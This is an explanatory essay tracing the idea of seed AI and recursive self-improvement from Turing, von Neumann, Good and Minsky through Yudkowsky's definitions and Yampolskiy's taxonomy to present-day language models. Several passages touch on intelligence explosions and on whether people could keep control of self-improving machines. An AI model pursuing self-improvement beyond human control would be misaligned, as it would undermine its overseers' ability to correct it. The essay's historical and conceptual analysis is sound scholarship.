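# Seed AI: self-improving software and the difference between weak and strong self-improvement

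## Why software that improves itself became a goal

A seed AI is a computer program that starts with limited ability and works on itself. Its makers intend it to understand how it operates, improve its own workings, and use each improvement to find the next. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name around 2000, but the idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing and John von Neumann had versions of it by 1950. Arthur Samuel then built a checkers program that actually improved through its own play, and in the 1960s I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky gave the idea something like its present form. These people wanted self-improvement for different reasons, which later writers have tended to conflate.

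### Some basic terms

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. People write programs as text called source code, which other software translates into instructions the hardware can execute. Computers generally keep instructions in the same memory as data, so a program can read and overwrite instructions, including its own. This makes it easy for software to change itself, but making changes that improve it is hard.

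A learning algorithm adjusts part of a program in response to examples or results, so the programmer does not have to set that part by hand. In today's AI systems, this part is usually a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose weights are the numbers that determine its output for each input. Training changes the weights but normally leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, only turns text into more text. To make it useful for work, engineers add a scaffold, the ordinary code, prompts and tools that let it open files, run programs and carry out tasks with many steps. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts current attempts at self-improvement partly by which layer changes, separating changes to the model's weights from changes to scaffolding code. A system can rewrite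 its scaffold while its weights stay the same.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems or versions of a system. Extra compute, meaning processing or the hardware that supplies it, often raises a benchmark score without any change to the program. For that reason, Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, does not count buying more memory or faster processors as recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at making further improvements.

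### A machine that is easier to build

Turing arrived at the idea by estimating the labour of programming. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He thought a machine with about a billion binary digits of storage should be able to play the game well. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, writing the program would take about sixty people fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

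Turing proposed instead to write a program for the mind of a child and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that programmers could write the mechanism fairly quickly and teaching would supply the rest. He assumed that educating the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child. KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* traces the idea to a lecture he gave in 1947 and a 1948 report that stayed unpublished for twenty years. He had also tried it on a small scale, with a machine that responded to rewards and punishments. The machine learned a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

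In this scheme, the child machine improves as it learns, but a human experimenter, not the machine, improves its design. Turing thought this redesign necessary because nobody will find a good design at the first attempt, and he compared it to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would cure it.

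Some critics held that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing replied that a machine might help to write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its behaviour. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He also saw a puzzle in how a machine's rules could change if they completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the complete rules stay fixed, and that learning changes lesser rules that apply only temporarily.

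Some of those humbler rules concern how to reason, such as Turing's example of not using a slow method once another has proved faster. He thought the machine might produce such rules from its own experience. This is closer to a seed AI than the child machine is, because a better rule for choosing methods would help with whatever the machine did next, including further learning.

Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are like the small pile, since an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and that a few are "supercritical", like the large one. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but offered no real argument that it could.

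### Machines that build more complex machines

Von Neumann, a mathematician who played a large part in designing early computers, had already raised a similar question about machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. To build an object, a machine seems to need both a full description of it and the means to assemble it, so one would expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. Living things, however, have become more complicated over the course of evolution. Von Neumann worked on this conflict in the late 1940s and, according to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, introduced his theory in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. Arthur Burks edited the material after von Neumann's death, and it appeared as a book only in 1966.

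Von Neumann proposed that both observations hold, but on different sides of a critical size. Below some minimum number of parts, an automaton (a machine that runs by itself) can build only automata simpler than itself. Above it, an automaton can build others that are as complex as itself or more so, and the process, in words quoted by Zhang and colleagues, "can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, assuming one or two dozen kinds of part, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

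To show that complexity need not fall when one machine builds another, von Neumann described a machine that reproduces. It floats among an unlimited supply of parts and has three components. The first, A, builds any machine whose coded description it receives. The second, B, turns one description into two copies. The third, C, controls the others. It has B copy the description, then has A build the machine, which uses up one copy, and finally attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and releases both. When the whole assembly receives a description of A, B and C, it produces another A, B and C with the description attached, which can then reproduce in the same way. The argument is not circular, because von Neumann specified all three components for descriptions in general before he chose this one.

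The description may also include another machine, D, which every descendant then inherits. A random change to the description of D passes an altered D to later generations, while a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. A line of machines could therefore come to do more than its ancestor, but nothing in the construction makes this likely. The description of D is as complex as D and must either be written by someone or arise by chance. Von Neumann still saw reproduction and evolution as a practical way to get complex automata that could solve real problems, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines.

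He left open how to measure complexity. He used the word "complication" for "the potentiality to do things", meaning how involved an object's operations are, not how involved the object itself is. Zhang and colleagues apply the critical size to today's language models by analogy. Because no measure of a model's complexity exists, they have to replace the count of parts with a test of whether a system can form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself.

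### Machines that design machines

The British statistician Good had in mind deliberate design, which, unlike random mutation, requires understanding. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture printed by IBM, Good (1959) argued that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. Good wrote that an "explosion" would clearly follow, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

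The better-known version is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note by Good reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

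A machine that outdoes people at design can improve on anything people have designed, so if people designed the machine itself, it can design something better than itself. The definition does not establish that the successor can do the same, because people did not design the successor. It also does not settle how large each gain would be or how long it would take. Good nevertheless thought it more probable than not that a machine that outdoes people at design would arrive within the twentieth century, in a passage reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

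Good wanted the machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it, a claim that opens his paper. His famous sentence about the last invention that people need ever make includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yampolskiy, among others, leaves out this condition when quoting the sentence, while Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

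Yampolskiy writes that early computer scientists often looked to self-improving systems as an easier path to true artificial intelligence. This describes Turing well but hardly fits Good, who argued that people must first build a machine cleverer than themselves by some other route, and that self-improvement comes afterwards.

Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, set a lower requirement for self-improvement. In September 1966 he wrote that a program could not improve itself much unless it had at least a crude understanding of how it solved problems and could recognize an improvement when it found one (reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*). With a model of its own workings, it could then apply its problem-solving power to itself. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do this. He thought the programs of the day were "not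 quite smart enough" because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which is the software version of von Neumann's degenerative case. Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" once programs could genuinely improve themselves, and he left open whether people could keep control of the machines.

Minsky's statement is the closest of these to a specification for a seed AI, because it names parts that somebody could try to build. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko was a later attempt at something like it. Yampolskiy quotes Good, Minsky and von Neumann together and dates all three to 1966. That year is right for Minsky's article and von Neumann's posthumous book, but Good's paper appeared in 1965, and von Neumann gave the Illinois lectures in 1949.

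### A program that learned checkers

Good (1962) remarked that the old cliché that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to had "begun to wear thin" now that computers played checkers and proved elementary theorems. Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote the first widely known program to improve its own play. He finished a learning version in 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program.

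The program chose moves by looking several turns ahead. It generated the possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions, and worked backwards, assuming each side would pick its best option. The scores came from a formula called an evaluation function. Samuel used a weighted sum, *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + …, in which each *f* measures a feature of the board, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each coefficient *c* sets how much that feature counts.

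The simpler of Samuel's two learning methods was rote learning, in which the program stored positions with the scores its search had given them. If a later three-move search ended on a stored position whose score also came from a three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then store the new score, so later searches could build on earlier gains. But these gains were limited. With about 53,000 positions on tape, the program was a better-than-average novice, and Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many to improve its middle game significantly.

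The second method changed the evaluation function itself. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept one formula throughout each game, while Alpha revised its formula after every move. Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current one. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the terms that had raised it deserved more weight. For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the direction of the term's contribution and the direction of the error, and it used these correlations to set the coefficients. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero, a crude way of getting it out of a dead end.

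The program also changed which terms it used. Samuel supplied 38, of which 16 were in use at any time. When a term repeatedly showed the weakest correlation, the program moved it to the back of the queue and replaced it with another. Samuel set one further term, the advantage in pieces, by hand and excluded it from the learning because it defined the program's goal. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to lose pieces.

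The program played extremely poorly in the first seven of 28 games. Fairly good amateurs who played it during the third group of seven called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Its learning was also erratic, so Samuel had the program bring in a new term every 32 moves instead of every eight, changed how it responded to an opponent's bad moves, and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before. Samuel warned that the figures were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula during some of the tests, but he still took the drop in losses as a sign of steadier learning.

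Fermat's Library, a site that annotates scientific papers, credits Samuel with defining machine learning as the study of how computers learn "without being explicitly programmed". The phrase does not appear in the body of the 1959 paper. In the closest passage, Samuel writes that programming computers to learn from experience should eventually remove the need for much of the detailed programming effort.

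### What improves, and what does the improving

Samuel's program improved its coefficients and its selection of terms using a learning routine of about 650 instructions, but the routine itself got better only when Samuel rewrote it. The program also could not invent new terms, because, as Samuel conceded, nobody had yet devised a satisfactory scheme for that. However, Alpha judged its old scores by looking ahead with the same formula it was trying to correct, so improving the formula also improved the scores it learned from. Samuel noticed this and called it a logical difficulty.

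The other authors are much less definite. Turing's machine modifies its own programs, but he did not specify whether it could also modify the part that does the modifying. In a manuscript written in 1952 and 1953, von Neumann asked whether automata could evolve from less efficient types to more efficient ones, but granted that "efficiency" needed a clearer meaning before the question could be usefully answered. Minsky required a program to recognise an improvement but proposed no way to measure one. Good's ultraintelligent machine designs other machines, which is not obviously *self*-improvement.

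Half a century later, Yampolskiy was still trying to define "self" and "improvement." A change that makes general-purpose software better in one field may make it worse in another, so "improvement" has to be measured against some standard. And if a program replaces most of its source code from one generation to the next, it is hard to say what "self" has improved. Yampolskiy instead speaks of recursive source-code improvement, in which a system builds a different system that achieves the same goals better. This is close to what Good had described in 1965.

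## What "seed AI" means

Minsky had asked for a program that understood, at least crudely, how it solved problems and could apply that skill to itself. Some thirty years later, Yudkowsky named such a program "seed AI" and then specified it at length. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), the fullest version of that specification, defines a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky wrote the paper at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it came out in a book in 2007. Most of the paper is a theory of general intelligence. Seed AI comes only in the third and last part, because Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence had to come first.

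### Where the name came from

The name "seed AI" goes back at least to September 1998. Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished web document, alternatively titled "The Art of Seed AIs", in a mailing list message called *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*. He credited the futurist Max More with provoking the document by challenging the claim that human-level AI implies AI beyond the human level.

A year later another member of the list dismissed talk of seed AIs turning on humanity. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, replied that he had invented the term and was not worried about that either. He explained that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite the code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can develop nanotechnology.

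In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) added that a seed AI would be "initially dumber than human" and proposed 2010 as the target date for building one. He considered Lenat's Eurisko the best existing example, which was a looser standard than he used in 2002, when he made general intelligence a precondition.

A second version of the web document appeared in May 2000. *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which later writers often cite for the term, followed in 2001. Yampolskiy gives its subtitle as "Creating Complete Minds Capable of Open-Ended Self-Improvement". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length study of how to make such a mind benevolent, Yudkowsky (2001) used it as the background theory, so by then he was taking the danger seriously.

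### The three parts of the definition

Yudkowsky judges a program's self-understanding by what the program can do with its model of itself. A data item called "hamburger" doesn't give a program any knowledge of hamburgers, and an item with the program's own name doesn't give it any knowledge of itself. He imagines an AI called Aisa that can detect when it uses a particular rule of thumb. With experience, Aisa learns to predict when it will use the rule and how well the rule will work. Finally, it acts on this knowledge, for example by giving more computing power to a process that has produced useful thoughts in similar situations.

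A seed AI would need this kind of knowledge at every level of its organisation. The paper describes five levels: code, sensory modalities (systems such as vision that turn raw input into something a mind can use), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. People have direct access only to the top of their own hierarchy. In Yudkowsky's example, a person can recall a birthday party but has no memory of how the hippocampus stored it.

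Self-modification also comes in degrees. In February 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel compared three imaginary brains. The first learns new ways of learning but keeps its basic mechanisms, as human brains do. The second can also adjust those mechanisms, such as by adding new neurotransmitters. The third can replace its neurons with something else. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, answered that the first brain is doing ordinary learning, which he counted as weak self-improvement. He compared the second brain's changes to deliberately changing the contents of one's mind, and the third's to deliberately changing one's source code.

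The third part of the definition, recursive self-improvement, requires that gains extend to the improver, the part of the system that finds, tests and installs changes. The AI only has to be *designed* for this, so a program could be a seed AI before it had improved anything, and it could remain one even if it never improved much.

### Not a way around the hard problem

Yudkowsky saw recursive self-improvement as something that follows once people have built a seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He rejected the idea, suggested by the word "seed", of something small and simple that grows by itself, and wrote that nobody can rely on self-improvement to turn an unintelligent core into an intelligent mind.

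His reason is a chicken-and-egg problem. Until the parts of an AI work together as a mind, there is no deliberate intelligence to help build it. Once they do, the mind will at first be very weak, and the weaker it is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand. It would have to start with small components and simple measures of performance that the programmers supply. Yudkowsky expected the programmers to entirely dominate their joint work with the AI in these early stages. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, guessed that about 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it improve itself and 10% into making it friendly.

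Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that after half a century of failed attempts to build an AI that learns and improves itself indefinitely, the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". The label best fits attempts to start from almost nothing, which Yudkowsky also thought hopeless in practice. But his version only moves the difficulty to building the general intelligence it starts from, which he called "a heroic feat" and which nobody knew how to do in 2002.

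He allowed one exception. A process without general intelligence might in theory produce it, as evolution did. He found this disturbing because he could think of no way to bring such a system within human morality.

### Becoming a cause of itself

When an AI improves one of its components, that component becomes partly the AI's work and partly its programmers'. Yudkowsky calls this self-encapsulation and uses it to explain how recursive self-improvement would begin.

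Suppose an AI rewrites the routine that retrieves its memories. If the programmers later make the AI more intelligent in some other way, it may revisit the routine and find a better version that it missed before. The programmers' one improvement has then led to a second, in a part of the system they did not touch. The better memory may in turn help the AI improve something else, though Yudkowsky says that a second round of improvement does not guarantee a third. If the AI has rewritten only a few small components, these secondary gains will be small compared with what the programmers do directly.

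How far an improvement spreads also depends on which parts of itself the AI has begun to improve. Yudkowsky thought an AI would find it easiest to improve its acquired expertise, harder to improve its basic mental abilities, and hardest to improve the computational machinery underneath them. For example, an AI that has learned some useful programming tricks has improved a little of its expertise but none of its machinery.

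Yudkowsky did not think an AI would need to match people overall before it could contribute. Compilers already did better than programmers at some tedious work, because a computer is fast and does not get bored. He also proposed giving the AI a sense for code. People recognize a face or a chair at once because they have a visual cortex, but the brain has no equivalent for programs. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and paints a picture one pixel at a time. He thought programs are so fragile because people have to write them this way.

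Yudkowsky called the new sense a codic modality. It would let an AI perceive the structure of a program much as people perceive objects. It might begin with a simple teaching language, then cover the languages of the AI's own thought processes, the language its programmers wrote it in, and finally the machine code of its hardware. An AI with this sense might program better than people while it was still well below them in most other ways. But he gave no design for it, and said programmers would first have to learn how to build sensory modalities at all.

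### The epochs of a seed AI

Yudkowsky used several scales to distinguish the kinds of progress a developing AI could make, and divided each into stages he called epochs. An AI could be far along one scale and near the start of another.

One scale measures how well the AI understands code. The optimizing compiler is at the bottom. It translates source code into machine instructions and makes them run faster without changing the method. For example, it might replace a multiplication by two with a faster addition. At the next stage, the AI understands what code is for. Yudkowsky's example is a stack, a store that returns the newest item first. A programmer can build one from an array, a row of neighbouring memory cells, or from a linked list, in which each item includes the location of the next. An AI at this stage would understand what the two have in common.

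At a higher level, the AI can connect a measure of its own thinking, such as how fast it recalls a concept, with the algorithm responsible, then invent and test a replacement. At the highest level, it understands intelligence as the product of the whole system and can trace that intelligence through its thought processes down to source code and stored data. For example, it might discover that its plans fail because it recalls the wrong past cases, and devise a new kind of memory. Yudkowsky added that an AI able to invent algorithms will not necessarily invent better ones than its programmers have.

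The scale for self-improvement starts with an AI that applies a fixed set of routines until it has nothing left to do. Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more the gains would stop. An AI at the next stage searches through possible changes, so more computing power can produce more improvement, but the amount needed rises steeply. If every decision has ten options, looking one decision further ahead means examining ten times as many combinations.

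The next stage is an AI that understands programming so well that it always sees more possible improvements than it has time to make. Most of them are minor, and only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of design. For example, it could tune every routine in its memory without ever thinking of a different kind of memory. At the last stage, the AI's own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of design. A better way of planning experiments, for instance, might let it evaluate designs it couldn't test before.

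The remaining scale compares the AI's work with the programmers' work:

- At first, a programmer with the AI gets no more done than a programmer with an ordinary compiler.
- The AI then improves a handful of components, perhaps a single search routine. This shows how far the project has come but hardly speeds it up.
- Under "strong" programmer domination, the AI does a significant part of the work, but nearly all progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. An AI that writes and debugs most of the code for a design that people thought of would be at this stage.
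- Under "weak" domination, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, new designs included. The programmers stay ahead because they are better at it, or because there are many of them and the AI is slow.

Yudkowsky stopped there on purpose because he thought the field treated the next stages, in which the AI equals and then overtakes its programmers, as taboo. He treated overall intelligence the same way, with a list that runs from single-purpose tools through "prehuman" AI to "infrahuman" AI, which has the same basic character as human intelligence but is substantially inferior. His test for the infrahuman stage was whether people who talk to the AI recognise a mind at the other end. He left out a human-level stage because he saw no reason for an AI to stay at that level for long.

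### How the meaning drifted

Later writers kept the name but often changed the conditions. Yampolskiy uses it for the smallest program that can start the process, which he compares to a minimal genome. He suggests that if this program turned out to be very small, people might find it by brute force, trying one program after another. Nobody would then have designed it, for self-understanding or any other purpose. He speculates that the process needs roughly human intelligence, even if the program is small. He also assumes that the seed AI is the smartest general AI in existence, because any smarter one could serve as the seed instead.

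The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), presents seed AI as a variation on Turing's child machine. The child machine mostly adds knowledge to a fixed architecture, while a seed AI also improves the architecture. This is close to Yudkowsky's meaning and allows programmers to help in the early stages. Bostrom is interested in whether people can choose starting conditions that let them survive the intelligence explosion that follows. The seed is then the last thing people fully control, and its goals matter as much as its ability.

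Encyclopedia entries have simplified the term most. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, defines a seed AI as an artificial general intelligence that recursively rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", probably starting from minimal intelligence. The version on the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research, lists two abilities that earlier approaches lack: understanding their own source code, and rewriting it while preserving their original goals. The encyclopedia article *Recursive self-improvement* places the term under the heading "seed improver", an architecture that gives a system the initial abilities it needs to improve itself recursively.

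Defining seed AI by the phrase "without human intervention" would exclude every epoch on Yudkowsky's scale of shared work, because programmers dominate all of them. The phrase describes the stage he hoped a seed AI would eventually reach. Under the 2002 definition, a system can be a seed AI while people still work on it.

### A language model as a test case

Large language models write code well and can explain the program that runs them, but that program is fairly short and consists mostly of instructions for arithmetic on the weights. Two models with the same program can differ enormously in ability, entirely because their weights differ. Nobody designed those weights for a person or a model to read. A language model could therefore understand and rewrite all of its source code, as the encyclopedia definitions require, and still understand little about how it thinks.

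The model could also modify its weights, given access to them, by running more training and testing the result. Training computes an adjustment for each weight, but neither the model nor its makers can usually tell how a particular adjustment affects a particular ability. An older version of the LessWrong entry already said that although any sufficiently intelligent being could work out how to improve itself recursively, this might be much harder for neural networks than for a system built for self-modification from the start.

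So a language model alone fits the 2002 definition poorly. A model with its scaffold fits better, because the scaffold is ordinary code that engineers can design for the model to read, change and test. An AI company fits in another way, since its staff and models together study their systems and build the successors, but then the "self" includes people.

Some of what Yudkowsky expected in 2002 has happened. He thought the stack example was beyond the AI of the day, at least if the AI had to work out the answer unaided, and language models now handle such questions routinely. General ability came before serious work on self-improvement. Models also became strong programmers while they were still weaker than people at other things, roughly as he thought a sense for code would allow. But they learned to program by training on code written by people, and this skill does not extend to their own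 weights, where a seed AI would need it most.

Yudkowsky blamed the past failures of AI on the search for a single simple principle, and thought that a mind would need many specialised parts designed by people. Language models instead came mostly from one general learning method used on a very large scale. As a result, their abilities also don't follow the order of his scale for understanding code. They can already propose changes to AI software and test whether they help, which belongs near the top of the scale. But they do this largely by trial and measurement, as human researchers do, and cannot trace their own intelligence down to the stored numbers that produce it.

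Much of the evidence from 2026 points to strong programmer domination, even though AI now writes a large share of the code at the companies that develop it. AIChief's *RSI the new AGI and still impossible to pin down* reports that five of 18 engineers at Anthropic thought Mythos, one of the company's earlier 2026 models, could soon replace a mid-level engineer if it had a better scaffold. Its reported weaknesses included taste, verification, understanding the organisation's priorities and managing ambiguous week-long tasks. These are mostly skills for deciding what to build and whether it worked, the part of the job that Yudkowsky expected programmers to keep longest. Newer models may have moved some of the work into the weakly dominated stage, where AI and engineers make the same kinds of improvement.

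These systems are harder to place on the scale for self-improvement. They can identify far more possible changes than anyone has time to try, so they are past the stage of inefficient blind search. An AI would reach the last stage only if its own changes made it intelligent enough to find kinds of improvement that it could not find before. The amount of code it writes doesn't show whether this has happened, because an AI could write nearly all of the code while people still supplied every idea that made new designs possible.

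## Self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy of self-improving software has three levels. In self-modification, software changes its own code without getting better at anything. In weak self-improvement, it gets better at its tasks but not at improving itself. In strong self-improvement, which Yampolskiy also calls recursive self-improvement, it gets better at improving itself as well. Zhang and colleagues still used the taxonomy in 2026 to classify language models.

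### Yampolskiy's three levels

Self-modification changes how a program's code looks but not its underlying algorithm, usually to hide something. Antivirus software often recognises a virus by a characteristic stretch of code, so a polymorphic virus disguises its code differently each time it copies itself. A metamorphic virus rewrites its instructions into others that do the same thing. Software companies use similar techniques, known as obfuscation, to stop competitors from figuring out how a product works.

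Weak self-improvement makes a program perform better within a fixed method. Yampolskiy's main example is the genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of candidate settings for a program. It scores each candidate with a formula written by the programmers, keeps the best, and mixes and randomly alters them to make the next population. The settings may become far better than any a person would have chosen, but the procedure for scoring, selecting and altering them stays the same. Samuel's checkers program is another example. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes a third, in which he expects self-improving systems to move resources from components that gain little from them to components that gain more. This raises overall performance without making any component more capable. Yampolskiy expects weak self-improvement to find the easy gains first and then fewer and smaller ones.

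A system capable of strong self-improvement can repeatedly replace its algorithm with a completely different one. Each new version should also be better than the original at producing future versions. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that did this.

Yampolskiy notes in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, a conference version of the same work, that the levels are nested, since recursive improvement is a kind of improvement and improvement is a kind of modification. He treats them as separate classes for convenience, so he uses "self-modification" to mean changes that don't help. Most writers use the word for any change a program makes to its own code, which includes the changes a seed AI makes to itself.

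### What counts as an improvement

Applying the taxonomy requires a standard for "better". The simplest is efficiency, or solving the same problems with less time or memory. Another is accuracy, which means making fewer errors or coming closer to the best possible solution. Both standards work only if the old and new versions are meant to do the same job.

Yampolskiy distinguishes linear gains in efficiency from larger, fundamental ones. Suppose a program sorts a list of *n* items in about *n*² steps. Doubling its speed is a linear gain, which halves the time for every list. Replacing it with a program that needs about *n* log *n* steps is a fundamental gain. This cuts the work for a million items from a trillion steps to about 20 million, and the advantage grows as lists get longer. Yampolskiy illustrates the difference with complexity classes, such as P (problems that a computer can solve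 reasonably quickly) and NP (problems whose solutions it can check reasonably quickly). But these classes group problems rather than programs, so a better program can't move a problem into an easier class. It can only show that the problem was easier than people thought. Yampolskiy also warns that constant factors can matter more in practice. For example, a program that needs 1,000*n* steps is slower than one that needs *n*² until *n* passes 1,000.

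Programs that do many things are harder to judge. Yampolskiy asks how anyone should compare two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker. Suppose an update raises a program's chess score from 60 to 70 and lowers its poker score from 50 to 45. If the games count equally, its average rises from 55 to 57.5. If poker counts three times as much as chess, its average falls from 52.5 to 51.25. We can't say whether the update is an improvement until somebody decides what the program is for. Yampolskiy also argues that every change involves such a trade-off, which is probably too strong, since removing a redundant calculation doesn't make the program worse at anything.

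A program could avoid the problem by accepting only changes that make nothing worse, but it can then get stuck. A new design often performs worse at first than an old one tuned for years, and the program would reject it before it could catch up. For a similar reason, Yampolskiy suspects that no system may be able to guarantee that it will never become less intelligent, even temporarily, while improving itself.

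He proposes measuring the intelligence of general-purpose software with IQ tests adapted for machines, but concedes that nobody knows how a system could test intelligence above its own level. He also remarks that recursively self-improving software, as he describes it, gets better at designing software and not only more intelligent in general. This suggests a narrower standard. If an update makes a system better at improving software but worse at chess, the system has improved in the way that matters for recursion. However, we can only tell whether it has become better at improving software by judging the software it produces, which again requires a standard. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) therefore defines self-improvement as improvement according to some evaluator, such as a set of tests, a proof checker or a human judge.

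### Programs that improve programs

A program that improves programs can be run on itself, but this isn't enough for strong self-improvement, because the gains can run out. Yampolskiy gives the example, which he credits to the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, of a program that makes other programs faster. In his illustrative figures, running it repeatedly on its own code yields a gain of 20%, then 3%, then nothing.

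The gains run out because the optimizer has to preserve what a program does, so its faster version finds the same improvements as the original, only sooner. A second pass can still help a little, because the code rearranged by the first may allow a few more improvements. Eventually the optimizer returns its own code unchanged, and further passes have no effect.

Measured by efficiency, the optimizer has become better at improving programs, since it does the same work in less time. If its search were limited to an hour, it could examine more possibilities after each gain in speed and might find changes it would otherwise have missed. Whether it kept improving would depend on how much the extra search found.

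*Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* describes an experiment in which a real program reached a similar limit. A program called the doctor looked for improvements to another called the patient. After two or three rounds, even the improved doctor could find nothing more to change. The account attributes this partly to the program's limited repertoire and deliberately simple starting point, and does not conclude that self-improvement must always fail.

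Yampolskiy is less cautious and presents the optimizer as an example of a general rule that systems with positive feedback always end up in a region they cannot leave. If this were always true, it would count against strong self-improvement too. But the example shows only that a program gains little from running on its own code if it must keep doing exactly what it did before.

Metalearning, or learning to learn, is harder to classify. Yampolskiy groups it with weak self-improvement and adopts Yudkowsky's description of it as a process in which one component optimizes a different one. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn from experience, consider what a system learns and how it uses it. The well-known method MAML learns a good starting point for training, but a fixed rule then does the training, so the system's way of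 learning stays the same. A learned optimizer, by contrast, is itself a rule for making later changes. Even so, if people train the optimizer once and then freeze it, nothing in the system gets better at producing optimizers.

Yampolskiy's conference paper is inconsistent about which systems count as recursively self-improving. It describes recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical, but later credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for it. One of these, from 1987, used genetic programming, the artificial evolution of whole programs, to evolve better genetic programming. Both statements can be true only if an algorithm can be recursive by design without producing the kind of improvement Yampolskiy has in mind.

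### Buying memory and inventing it

Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory as recursive self-improvement, because it leaves a system no better at improving itself. He writes that the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory to qualify.

A system could invent a new type of memory without getting better at inventing things, as a competent engineer might. The invention would be a step in recursive self-improvement only if the new memory, or something the system learned while developing it, helped with the next invention. Yampolskiy expects better hardware mostly to speed a system up, and thinks the system would need new algorithms to get better at improving itself.

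His rule has the odd consequence that an AI might become extremely powerful by buying better hardware or software, without ever counting as recursively self-improving. He reports that Hall suggested an AI would do better to earn money and buy such improvements than to work on itself, because it could not compete with specialists such as Intel. The rule is still reasonable, because it separates how capable a system is from where its capability came from. Researchers can apply it by giving the old and new versions the same hardware and checking whether the new one still does better.

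### The cost of requiring growing gains

Yampolskiy also includes in his definition a prediction that a truly recursive system should not be subject to diminishing returns and that its improvements "would become more substantial with time". Elsewhere in the same paper, he counts a system that can make only one fundamental improvement as the most trivial case of recursive self-improvement, and leaves open whether any system could make infinitely many. The single-improvement case is hard to reconcile with his prediction, since a system that improves only once cannot make increasingly large improvements.

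If growing gains are a requirement, nobody can be sure that a system meets it. Five rounds of growing gains do not guarantee a sixth, so a system could qualify for a while and then stop qualifying when it reached a plateau.

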